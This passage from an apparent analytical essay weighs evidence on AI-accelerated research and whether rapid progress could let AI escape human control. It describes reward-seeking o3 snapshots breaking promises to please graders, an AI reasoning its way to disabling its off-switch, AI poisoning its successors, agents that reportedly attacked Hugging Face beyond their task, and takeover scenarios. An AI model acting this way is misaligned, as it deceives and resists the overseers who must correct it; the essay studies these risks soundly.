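Nobody knows how to convert such a figure into the speed of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of labour and on compute for experiments. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it does before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would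 be enough. If that is right, the survey answers imply that Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace of progress.

### Signs that progress itself has sped up

To measure the pace of progress directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

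*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's researchers tentatively credit AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

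*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's single doubling came a year later, so it might be the same one-time gain arriving late.

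METR's researchers partly agree, since they think causes other than AI played a larger role in late 2025. A new training method would raise the pace once, while a feedback loop would keep raising it. So if Anthropic's pace stays at about double the old rate through 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will look more plausible. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model will make the result harder to interpret.

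Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

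If the pace of progress doubles, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Premise 3 requires a speed-up several times larger, so the measurements are much stronger evidence for a feedback loop than for an explosion.

### How much came from algorithms

An explosion driven by software alone requires algorithms to improve quickly without more hardware. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

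*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports a claim by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that bears on premise 3. He said that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs grow little. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that most Claude models that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could still have used more.

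Training the finished model also accounts for only part of the compute a developer uses. Researchers may have run thousands of compute-heavy experiments to find the algorithms that let the final run use less. Kaplan's figures therefore show that better algorithms can replace a great deal of training compute, but they don't show that a developer could keep finding such algorithms without more compute for experiments.

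### Diminishing returns to research

Chan and colleagues consider whether several obstacles could prevent an explosion, beginning with ideas that get harder to find. Their main evidence comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the value of 1 at which progress starts to accelerate. Tadepalli lists two of them alongside other researchers' estimates:

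| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (another team) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess (another team) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This assumes that AI has fully automated research, that r stays the same, and that there are no other obstacles.

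The historical estimates may be too high because compute was also growing quickly. Some algorithms save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so part of their measured benefit came from extra hardware. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, found that efficiency rose roughly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and attributed almost all of this gain to changes that depend on scale or build on such changes. The changes that did not depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold.

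In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that the bias is small if companies measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In his made-up example, a company trebles its training compute in a year and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. With compute fixed, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Since r is proportional to the logarithm of the gain, correcting for this lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, so even a modest bias could determine whether r is above 1.

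Other errors could mean that the true value of r is higher than estimated. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools and further training on specific tasks. Researchers also measure effort crudely. Ho and Whitfill, for example, counted the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

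### Not enough compute for experiments

Thinking of an idea takes little compute compared with testing it on a large model. If a convincing test takes 1 percent of the compute of a full training run, and a developer reserves as much compute for tests as for the run itself, the developer can carry out 100 tests per run, whether it has a thousand researchers or 20 million. More efficient algorithms do not raise that number if developers use them to train a more powerful model on the same hardware, because a test at 1 percent of that model's size still takes 1 percent of the compute used to train it.

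In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers. If only the total amount of compute matters, labour can replace it easily and an explosion remains possible. If useful experiments must grow in step with frontier models, labour can hardly replace compute, and a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion.

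Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. In April 2026, Anthropic's AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two people working for a week closed 23 percent. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If that is typical, millions of automated researchers could produce many ideas that work only at small scale.

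### Data, judgement and long training runs

Developers may also run short of text to train on. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. But models can also learn from their own attempts at tasks where a computer can check the result, including much of AI research. A data shortage is therefore more likely to hold back other abilities than to slow the loop.

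The most important research task that may resist automation is judging which problems to study and which results to trust. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what to do next. A separate Claude rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

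Anthropic argues that most progress comes from small improvements and that AI would speed up research even if people kept making the big decisions. This could plausibly make research a few times faster, but people who must approve every new direction would eventually limit the pace. Theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome such limits, but nobody has measured which tasks will take longest to automate.

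Long training runs limit how often developers can train a model from scratch, but Kaplan's data suggest that they don't always need to. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5. Large gains can evidently come from later stages of training, but those stages also take time and compute, and nobody knows how much they can improve a model without a better starting point.

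### A model in which two things must improve

Tadepalli's model separates capability from efficiency and gives each its own r. Progress keeps accelerating only if both values are above 1, because the slower of the two eventually limits overall progress.

*Efficiency returns* are the growth rate of AI's efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the work AI gets from each unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of frontier developers about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so

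efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

A doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that an explosion requires.

For *capability returns*, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the share of research that only people can do is shrinking. Since nobody has published a full list of research tasks, he uses METR's time horizon:

capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g)

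- *h*, the growth rate of the time horizon, is 1.93 a year.
- *s*, the part of that growth due to software rather than more compute, is 0.46.
- *k*, which describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks, is 1.31. At this value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.
- *σ* (sigma), set at 0.61, describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 it cannot do so at all.
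- *g*, the growth rate of research effort, is again 0.86.

With unrounded inputs, this gives 3.45. The 95 percent intervals are wide (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability), so either value could be too low for an explosion.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1. Only capability was high enough in 37 percent, only efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

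Efficiency usually decides the result because it was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Kaplan's account changes little here if it means only that algorithms contributed more to capability. Raising s from 0.46 to 0.7 would lift the capability returns to about 5.3, but efficiency would still be the limiting factor.

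Published estimates of efficiency growth differ enormously. Dividing each by Tadepalli's figure for research effort shows how much depends on the choice:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it describes | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.1 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's combined estimate | 1.07 |
| 3.2-fold | Compute to run open models at a fixed test score | 1.4 |
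| 4-fold | Amodei's guess in 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.6 |
| 6.3-fold | Training efficiency, as Chan and colleagues use it | 2.1 |

Tadepalli's measure is the compute needed to run a model, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. The table's estimates of training efficiency are proxies for that measure, and may be poor ones.

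His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu found could be a decisive obstacle. Including it could only make an explosion harder. But the model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it treats an AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, and it never reaches full automation, which some experts expect within a few years.

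### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most thorough case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His target is the claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He argues that growth of this kind would be extraordinary and needs strong evidence, which the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom had not supplied in their well-known defences of it. He then gives reasons to expect improvement to slow down:

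- *Ideas get harder to find.* Doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.
- *One slow part can hold back the rest.* Faster algorithms achieve little if progress also depends on hardware or experiments that improve slowly.
- *Physical resources are limited.* Chips cannot shrink forever, and data centres need energy and materials.
- *More computing power buys less and less intelligence.* Exponential growth in computing has produced only steady, linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

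The chip example is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. Chip density doubled about every two years, so it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, which means r was about 5. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because the measure of effort includes spending on equipment. Progress can still accelerate when ideas get much harder to find, if each idea adds enough to the research workforce.

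Thorstad's point about linear gains depends partly on the scale used to measure them. In chess ratings, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. But he is right that a huge gain in computing may bring only a modest gain in what a machine can do, as Davidson and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggests.

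His point about slow parts is harder to answer, and the disagreement over compute for experiments is an example of it. Physical limits matter less to premise 3, which requires only that years of progress fit into months. A burst that soon ran into a limit would disprove the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, but it could still leave people too little time to react.

Other sceptics stress that useful knowledge comes from contact with the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that self-driving cars improved slowly because developers had to gather experience on real roads without endangering people. A superhuman scientist would also have to wait for cells to grow and factories to start production. Anthropic accepts much of this and writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

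The usual reply is that AI can improve its own software without building roads or growing cells. This reply holds for speed and for tasks with clear answers, where METR found progress had doubled. It holds less well for open-ended tasks, where models that excel on benchmarks often disappoint. Slow real-world testing remains a strong objection to the idea that an AI would master biology or manufacturing within the same few months.

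### Measurements that would decide the matter

Four measurements would settle much of the disagreement, and AI companies could make all of them:

- *How fast the compute needed to run a frontier model falls at a fixed level of performance.* Tadepalli calculates that this alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all his other inputs together.
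- *How much new algorithms save with training compute held fixed.* Davidson suggests training this year's algorithms with last year's amount of compute, which would remove the bias from growing hardware.
- *How large an experiment must be before its result holds for a frontier model.* If the necessary size grows in step with the models, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result applies.
- *How companies divide their research spending* among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues need these figures for a better estimate of r.

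If efficiency returns were well below 1, or if experiments had to grow along with frontier models, a lasting explosion from software alone would be unlikely. If returns were well above 1 and small experiments were reliable, it would be likely once AI could do nearly all the research. Companies could also run controlled experiments, as Ho and Whitfill urge in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. For example, they could give similar teams different numbers of AI agents and different amounts of compute, then compare what the teams discover.

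Competition is a large part of why outsiders lack this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR's researchers had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It has since published its loss curve and, according to oaoage, plans to share more data with OpenAI and others. Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to regulators and outside auditors, who could study them without passing them on to rivals.

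## Why AI built in a hurry might escape human control

Fast progress alone doesn't put AI beyond human control. If every new model did what its developers intended, an intelligence explosion would give them very powerful but obedient machines. Premise 4 therefore needs reasons to expect that models would pursue goals their developers didn't intend and that people could not correct them.

The usual argument is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that training may give it goals nobody chose, and that most goals would give it a reason to gain resources and keep people from stopping it. Any developer would face these problems, but one in a hurry has less chance of noticing and fixing them.

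### Intelligence does not settle the goal

A chess program looks for moves that raise its score for a position. If a programmer reversed the sign of that score, the same program would search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Its skill is in finding ways to reach a goal that the programmer chose. Philosophers generalize this idea in the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

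A system far more intelligent than people could still pursue a pointless or cruel goal, though many find this hard to believe. People do give up goals after thinking about them, but usually because the goal conflicts with something else they care about. A system that cared about nothing else would have no such reason. It might understand human wishes perfectly without sharing them, as a good swindler does. This reasoning would fail if some moral truths motivated every mind that understood them. Some philosophers think such truths exist, but relying on them for safety would be reckless.

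A more practical objection is that real models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. The orthogonality thesis does not refute this objection, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Whether real systems develop harmful goals depends on how people train them.

### Training rewards what a model does

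*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both behaviours earned the same reward. Similarly, a system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to identify which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than recognise signs of the disease.

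Developers can fix mistakes like these. If they move the coin around, running right no longer earns the reward, and further training removes the habit. This works as long as the unwanted goal eventually leads to behaviour that someone can recognise as wrong.

Højmark and colleagues describe a goal that may never become visible that way, which they call *reward-seeking*. A model might learn to pursue high scores from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs during training, rather than what its developers want. Where the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeker acts just like a model that shares its developers' aims, so training doesn't correct it. Where the grader scores behaviour wrongly, training favours the reward-seeker. If developers catch a reward-seeker misbehaving and penalise it, it may learn only that graders give that behaviour low scores in that kind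 of situation.

### Experiments on reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to distinguish the two goals. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour while another authority, such as the company's leadership or its users, preferred the opposite. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same task. The more their behaviour diverged, each towards what its grader supposedly rewarded, the more reward-seeking the model was. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the task instructions because a model might disbelieve an odd instruction or recognise it as a test.

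They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken partway through its reinforcement learning and without any safety training. In one experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to finish a coding task. It broke the promise in the following share of about 300 runs for each figure:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
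|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. But it nearly always kept its promise after seeing documents that indicated honesty would score well, even though in that version the company's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

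A second experiment used harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later snapshots had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

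The researchers also studied gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and a version of it that other people had trained to cheat on tests to score higher. On average, the documents shifted the cheating version's behaviour toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training in one narrow kind of cheating had apparently made the model sensitive to graders in a much broader way.

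Together the experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a goal that nobody chose. They are weaker evidence about the models people use, which also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this training would solve the problem. They cite a 2025 study in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders, but they call that support preliminary. They also can't tell from their method whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

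### Why many goals call for the same means

An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paper clips would both do better with more money, energy and compute, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Nick Bostrom named this pattern *instrumental convergence* in 2012, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne note in *AI Safety*.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make deliveries. It will make 100 if it runs, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off before it starts, so it can expect to make 90 on average. Disabling the switch would take the time of two deliveries, but the AI would then be certain to make the other 98. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though it does not fear death or want power.

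Two changes to the example matter a great deal:

- *The attempt might fail.* If people would respond to a failed attempt by shutting the AI down for good, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90/98, or about 92 percent. A weak system and a strong one with exactly the same goal would then behave differently, and tests on the weak one would give no warning.
- *The AI might also care about accepting correction.* If leaving the switch alone is worth as much to it as 10 deliveries, it will never disable the switch, however capable it is.

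The argument suggests that a capable AI is likely, though not certain, to resist its makers unless training instils a strong enough preference for accepting correction. Developers try to instil one, but an AI that seeks reward would act as if it had this preference for as long as graders rewarded it. If it wanted approval only as a means to something else, it would have no reason to keep acting that way once nobody could correct it.

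*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) answers several common objections. Nielsen argues that people will build AI with its own agenda because assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better when they can act on their own, and markets reward this more than they reward safety. He points out that people have already handed much power to machines. Trading algorithms, for example, contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect that people could simply turn off a dangerous AI, since they could hardly turn off Facebook now that so many interests depend on it.

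These replies show that people will probably give AI a lot of freedom to act and find it hard to take back, but not that the AI would use this freedom against them. Facebook, for example, is hard to close because people want it open, not because its software resists. Nielsen himself thinks a better objection is that laws, norms and institutions could restrain AI as they restrain other powerful actors, though only if they keep pace with what AI can do.

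### From present models to superintelligence

The late snapshot of o3 pursued a grader's approval rather than land or power plants, so the experiments support the claim about unintended goals much more than the claim about resources. A system that only wanted approval would be dangerous mainly if its graders judged badly, if nobody was grading, or if it became able to take over the grading. Højmark and colleagues raise all three possibilities, but their experiments did not test the last.

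The mechanism could well carry over to superintelligence. If developers still train by reinforcement learning, a high score still won't show whether a system did the job or only satisfied the grader. This ambiguity would probably get worse, because people would struggle to judge work they couldn't do themselves. But a gap of 78 points in one artificial coding task can't be used to estimate how often a much more capable system would turn on its developers. The method might also stop working, since a more capable model may be harder to fool with invented documents.

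Nielsen compares the debate to early climate science. The physicists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they trusted different simple models, and satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks work on superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models. It also has a difficulty that climate science never had, because a superintelligence may act in ways people cannot foresee.

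### What speed adds

Speed most directly reduces the time developers have to study each generation of AI. Suppose finding a model's serious flaws takes six months. If a new generation appears every year, developers can apply what they learn to the next one. With a new generation every three months, the model's second successor will be arriving by the time they understand the first.

People may also come to know less about AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that as humans do less of it, they lose both the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. This has partly begun at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. AI could do some of the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security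 Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

A third problem is that flaws can spread from one generation to the next. An AI that writes training data and designs graders for its successor may pass on its own errors by accident. A misaligned AI might also do so deliberately, which Chan and colleagues describe as "poisoning" its successor. To illustrate, if each handover had a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody caught, four handovers in a year would bring an 8 percent chance of at least one such flaw, and 26 would bring a 41 percent chance. But people might find an old flaw in a later model and remove it. A misaligned AI might also be reluctant to build a successor, as Good suspected in 1962, since it would have no guarantee that the successor shared its goals.

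Fast progress also widens the gap between the system that people test and the one they use. If AI progressed ten times as fast as before, a three-month-old safety assessment would be as outdated as a two-and-a-half-year-old one was at the old pace. In the delivery example, the tested system could have a poor chance of disabling its switch, while the one in use has a very good chance. This gap would strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to Kraus that methods which worked on a weak system may fail on a strong one.

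Developers could avoid much of this by testing every generation thoroughly before using it to build the next, however quickly they could build. But testing would slow them down, and delay matters most in a close race. Progress may also be uneven. Chan and colleagues note that AI could far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it did so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

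Chan and colleagues think losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They do not extend this claim to other species.

### AI as an ordinary tool

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They reject the idea that AI is a new kind of being that people must either tame or obey. They think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies.

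Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence has no effect on the world without power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI gets power when people deploy it and give it access to things. In 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Developers and users can audit a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs, and let people step in when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of control is possible without alignment and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, an AI's unintended goals matter much less, because it would lack the means to act on them.

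*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, accepts that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better. It denies that they would work against a far more capable AI. A spy agency has excellent computer security but still worries about whether its employees are loyal, because no security system is good enough to make their loyalty irrelevant.

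The two sides also disagree about where the danger begins. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks arise when AI is deployed, which happens slowly in fields such as medicine because mistakes have serious consequences and regulators are strict. The AI Futures Project replies that the pace depends on the most eager users, including AI companies, which face little regulation. The OpenAI agents that went beyond their task and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing, so controls that begin at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

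Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project answers that uncertainty is no reason to act as if we are safe, and recalls people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. The asteroid example partly supports both sides, since astronomers were right not to treat the collision as likely but still took the measurements.

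In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", which recursive self-improvement might cause. This is narrower than the 2025 restatement, which applied the framework even to AI that improved itself. He takes self-improvement seriously but is not very worried about it. To rule out premise 4, he and Kapoor would need to show that outside controls still work when the system is more capable than its auditors, and that they work inside AI companies as well as in hospitals and banks.

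### AI that speeds up safety research

If AI can do years of capability research in months, it might also do years of safety research in months. Anthropic's AI agents have started on this by studying how to supervise stronger models, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give an argument against expecting safety research to help. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. If someone hands her chalk for a better grip, she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall kills her instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, safety work that prevents small failures might let developers build more powerful systems before the first large failure. They present this as a puzzle for others to solve, and the obvious solution is to deny that a fall is certain.

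Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would then have to improve faster than danger grows, and they doubt that it can. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Each step toward perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, a short period with danger ahead could be enough for a catastrophe.

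Arithmetic supports part of their reply. If each generation of AI had a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance over 100 generations would be 63 percent. But if the risk started at 1 percent and halved with each generation, the total would never reach 2 percent. Safety research can therefore be imperfect, but it has to keep lowering the risk quickly.

People who put their hopes in AIs as researchers therefore need evidence of such a fall. They also need a way to trust the research, which is easy when people can check the answer, as when an AI finds a security hole and a programmer confirms it. But nobody can test whether a superintelligence will stay obedient once it no longer has to. A reward-seeking AI researcher might produce work on that question that is wrong but that its graders like.

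Nielsen adds that some safety research may hasten the danger. Training on human feedback, which began partly as alignment work, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped start the current race.

### Risk as a matter of choice

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and he objects to people who discuss building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts that the risk can never be zero, but writes of AI's risks in general that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

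This is compatible with a high risk on the present course. A surgeon may be right that an operation is safe when done carefully and still be alarmed at how most hospitals perform it. To support the optimistic half of his claim, Amodei would have to name methods that keep a superintelligence under control, or at least tests that would show in time that those methods had failed. His company's head of alignment science says that no plan for aligning superintelligence exists yet.

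Amodei would also have to show that developers in general will make the right choices. Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and any one of them could cause a disaster. If all five are careful and each runs a 1 percent risk, the combined risk is about 5 percent. If one is careless and runs a 20 percent risk, the combined risk rises to about 23 percent, and the other four could not bring it below 20 percent by being more careful. Amodei hopes that well-built AI could lower the risk by defending people against badly built AI. How much it would help depends on whether defence against a hostile superintelligence is possible and whether the careful developers finish first.

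## Whether an AI out of control would destroy or spare living things

Even if an AI has escaped human control and nobody can stop it, Premise 5 depends on the AI having a motive to destroy living things. Humans could wipe out the giant panda within a few years, but they don't, because hardly anyone wants to.

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to living things would not leave them alone.

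### Resources, threats and side effects

Living things contain energy, so an AI could burn them as fuel. Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun would supply far more, but the AI could use both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), life on Earth would freeze even if the AI left it alone.

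According to Soares, burning a forest yields only as much energy as it receives from the sun in ten days. An AI that plans further ahead than ten days would gain much more from the land and sunlight than from burning the trees. Every species that needs land or sunlight is therefore at risk, even if its bodies would provide little fuel.

The other motive Soares gives for an AI to kill applies only to people. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. He thought that killing them would be easier for the AI than guarding against whatever they built next. Other species can't build a rival AI, so this motive would lead to their deaths only if the weapon used against humans also harmed them. A virus engineered to kill humans might leave nearly all other species alive.

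The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. The motive is therefore strongest for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity.

Christiano thought an AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate as a side effect, and that this was a more plausible and more important risk than a Dyson sphere. Such an AI could kill other species even if it needed nothing from them, because all species would be exposed to the same changes in air, water and temperature.

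One side effect is unavoidable, since nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much this would warm a planet whose energy use keeps growing:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) · S))^¼ − 1

- *ΔT* is the warming, and *T₀* is the average surface temperature without it, 288 kelvin (15 °C).
- *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, now about 0.04 watts.
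- *A* is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- *S* is the sunlight that arrives from space, 1,360 watts per square metre.

Solving for Q shows how far energy use would have to grow to reach three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss:

| Warming | Possible result | Energy use, compared with 2022 | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
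| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 510 times | 315 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 1,050 times | 351 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 4,300 times | 422 years | 12 years |

Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800. The yearly doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why a self-expanding machine industry would be a different kind of problem. The formula gives the average temperature at which the planet would settle. It leaves out further warming from atmospheric changes, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming and overestimates how long it would take. The table also assumes that the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fusion. Solar power would add much less heat.

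### Why nature might not recover

If an AI killed every human, it would still be there afterward, using the land, water and light that wild species need, and those species would have to compete with an industry that kept growing. Many people find some comfort in the thought that forests would grow back over the cities if a war or a pandemic killed everyone. Nature would recover in that case because the cause of the damage would have disappeared along with the people.

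This argument depends on the growth. If the AI killed people and then ran only a few data centres, wild animals would probably have more room than they do now, because farms and cities would be empty.

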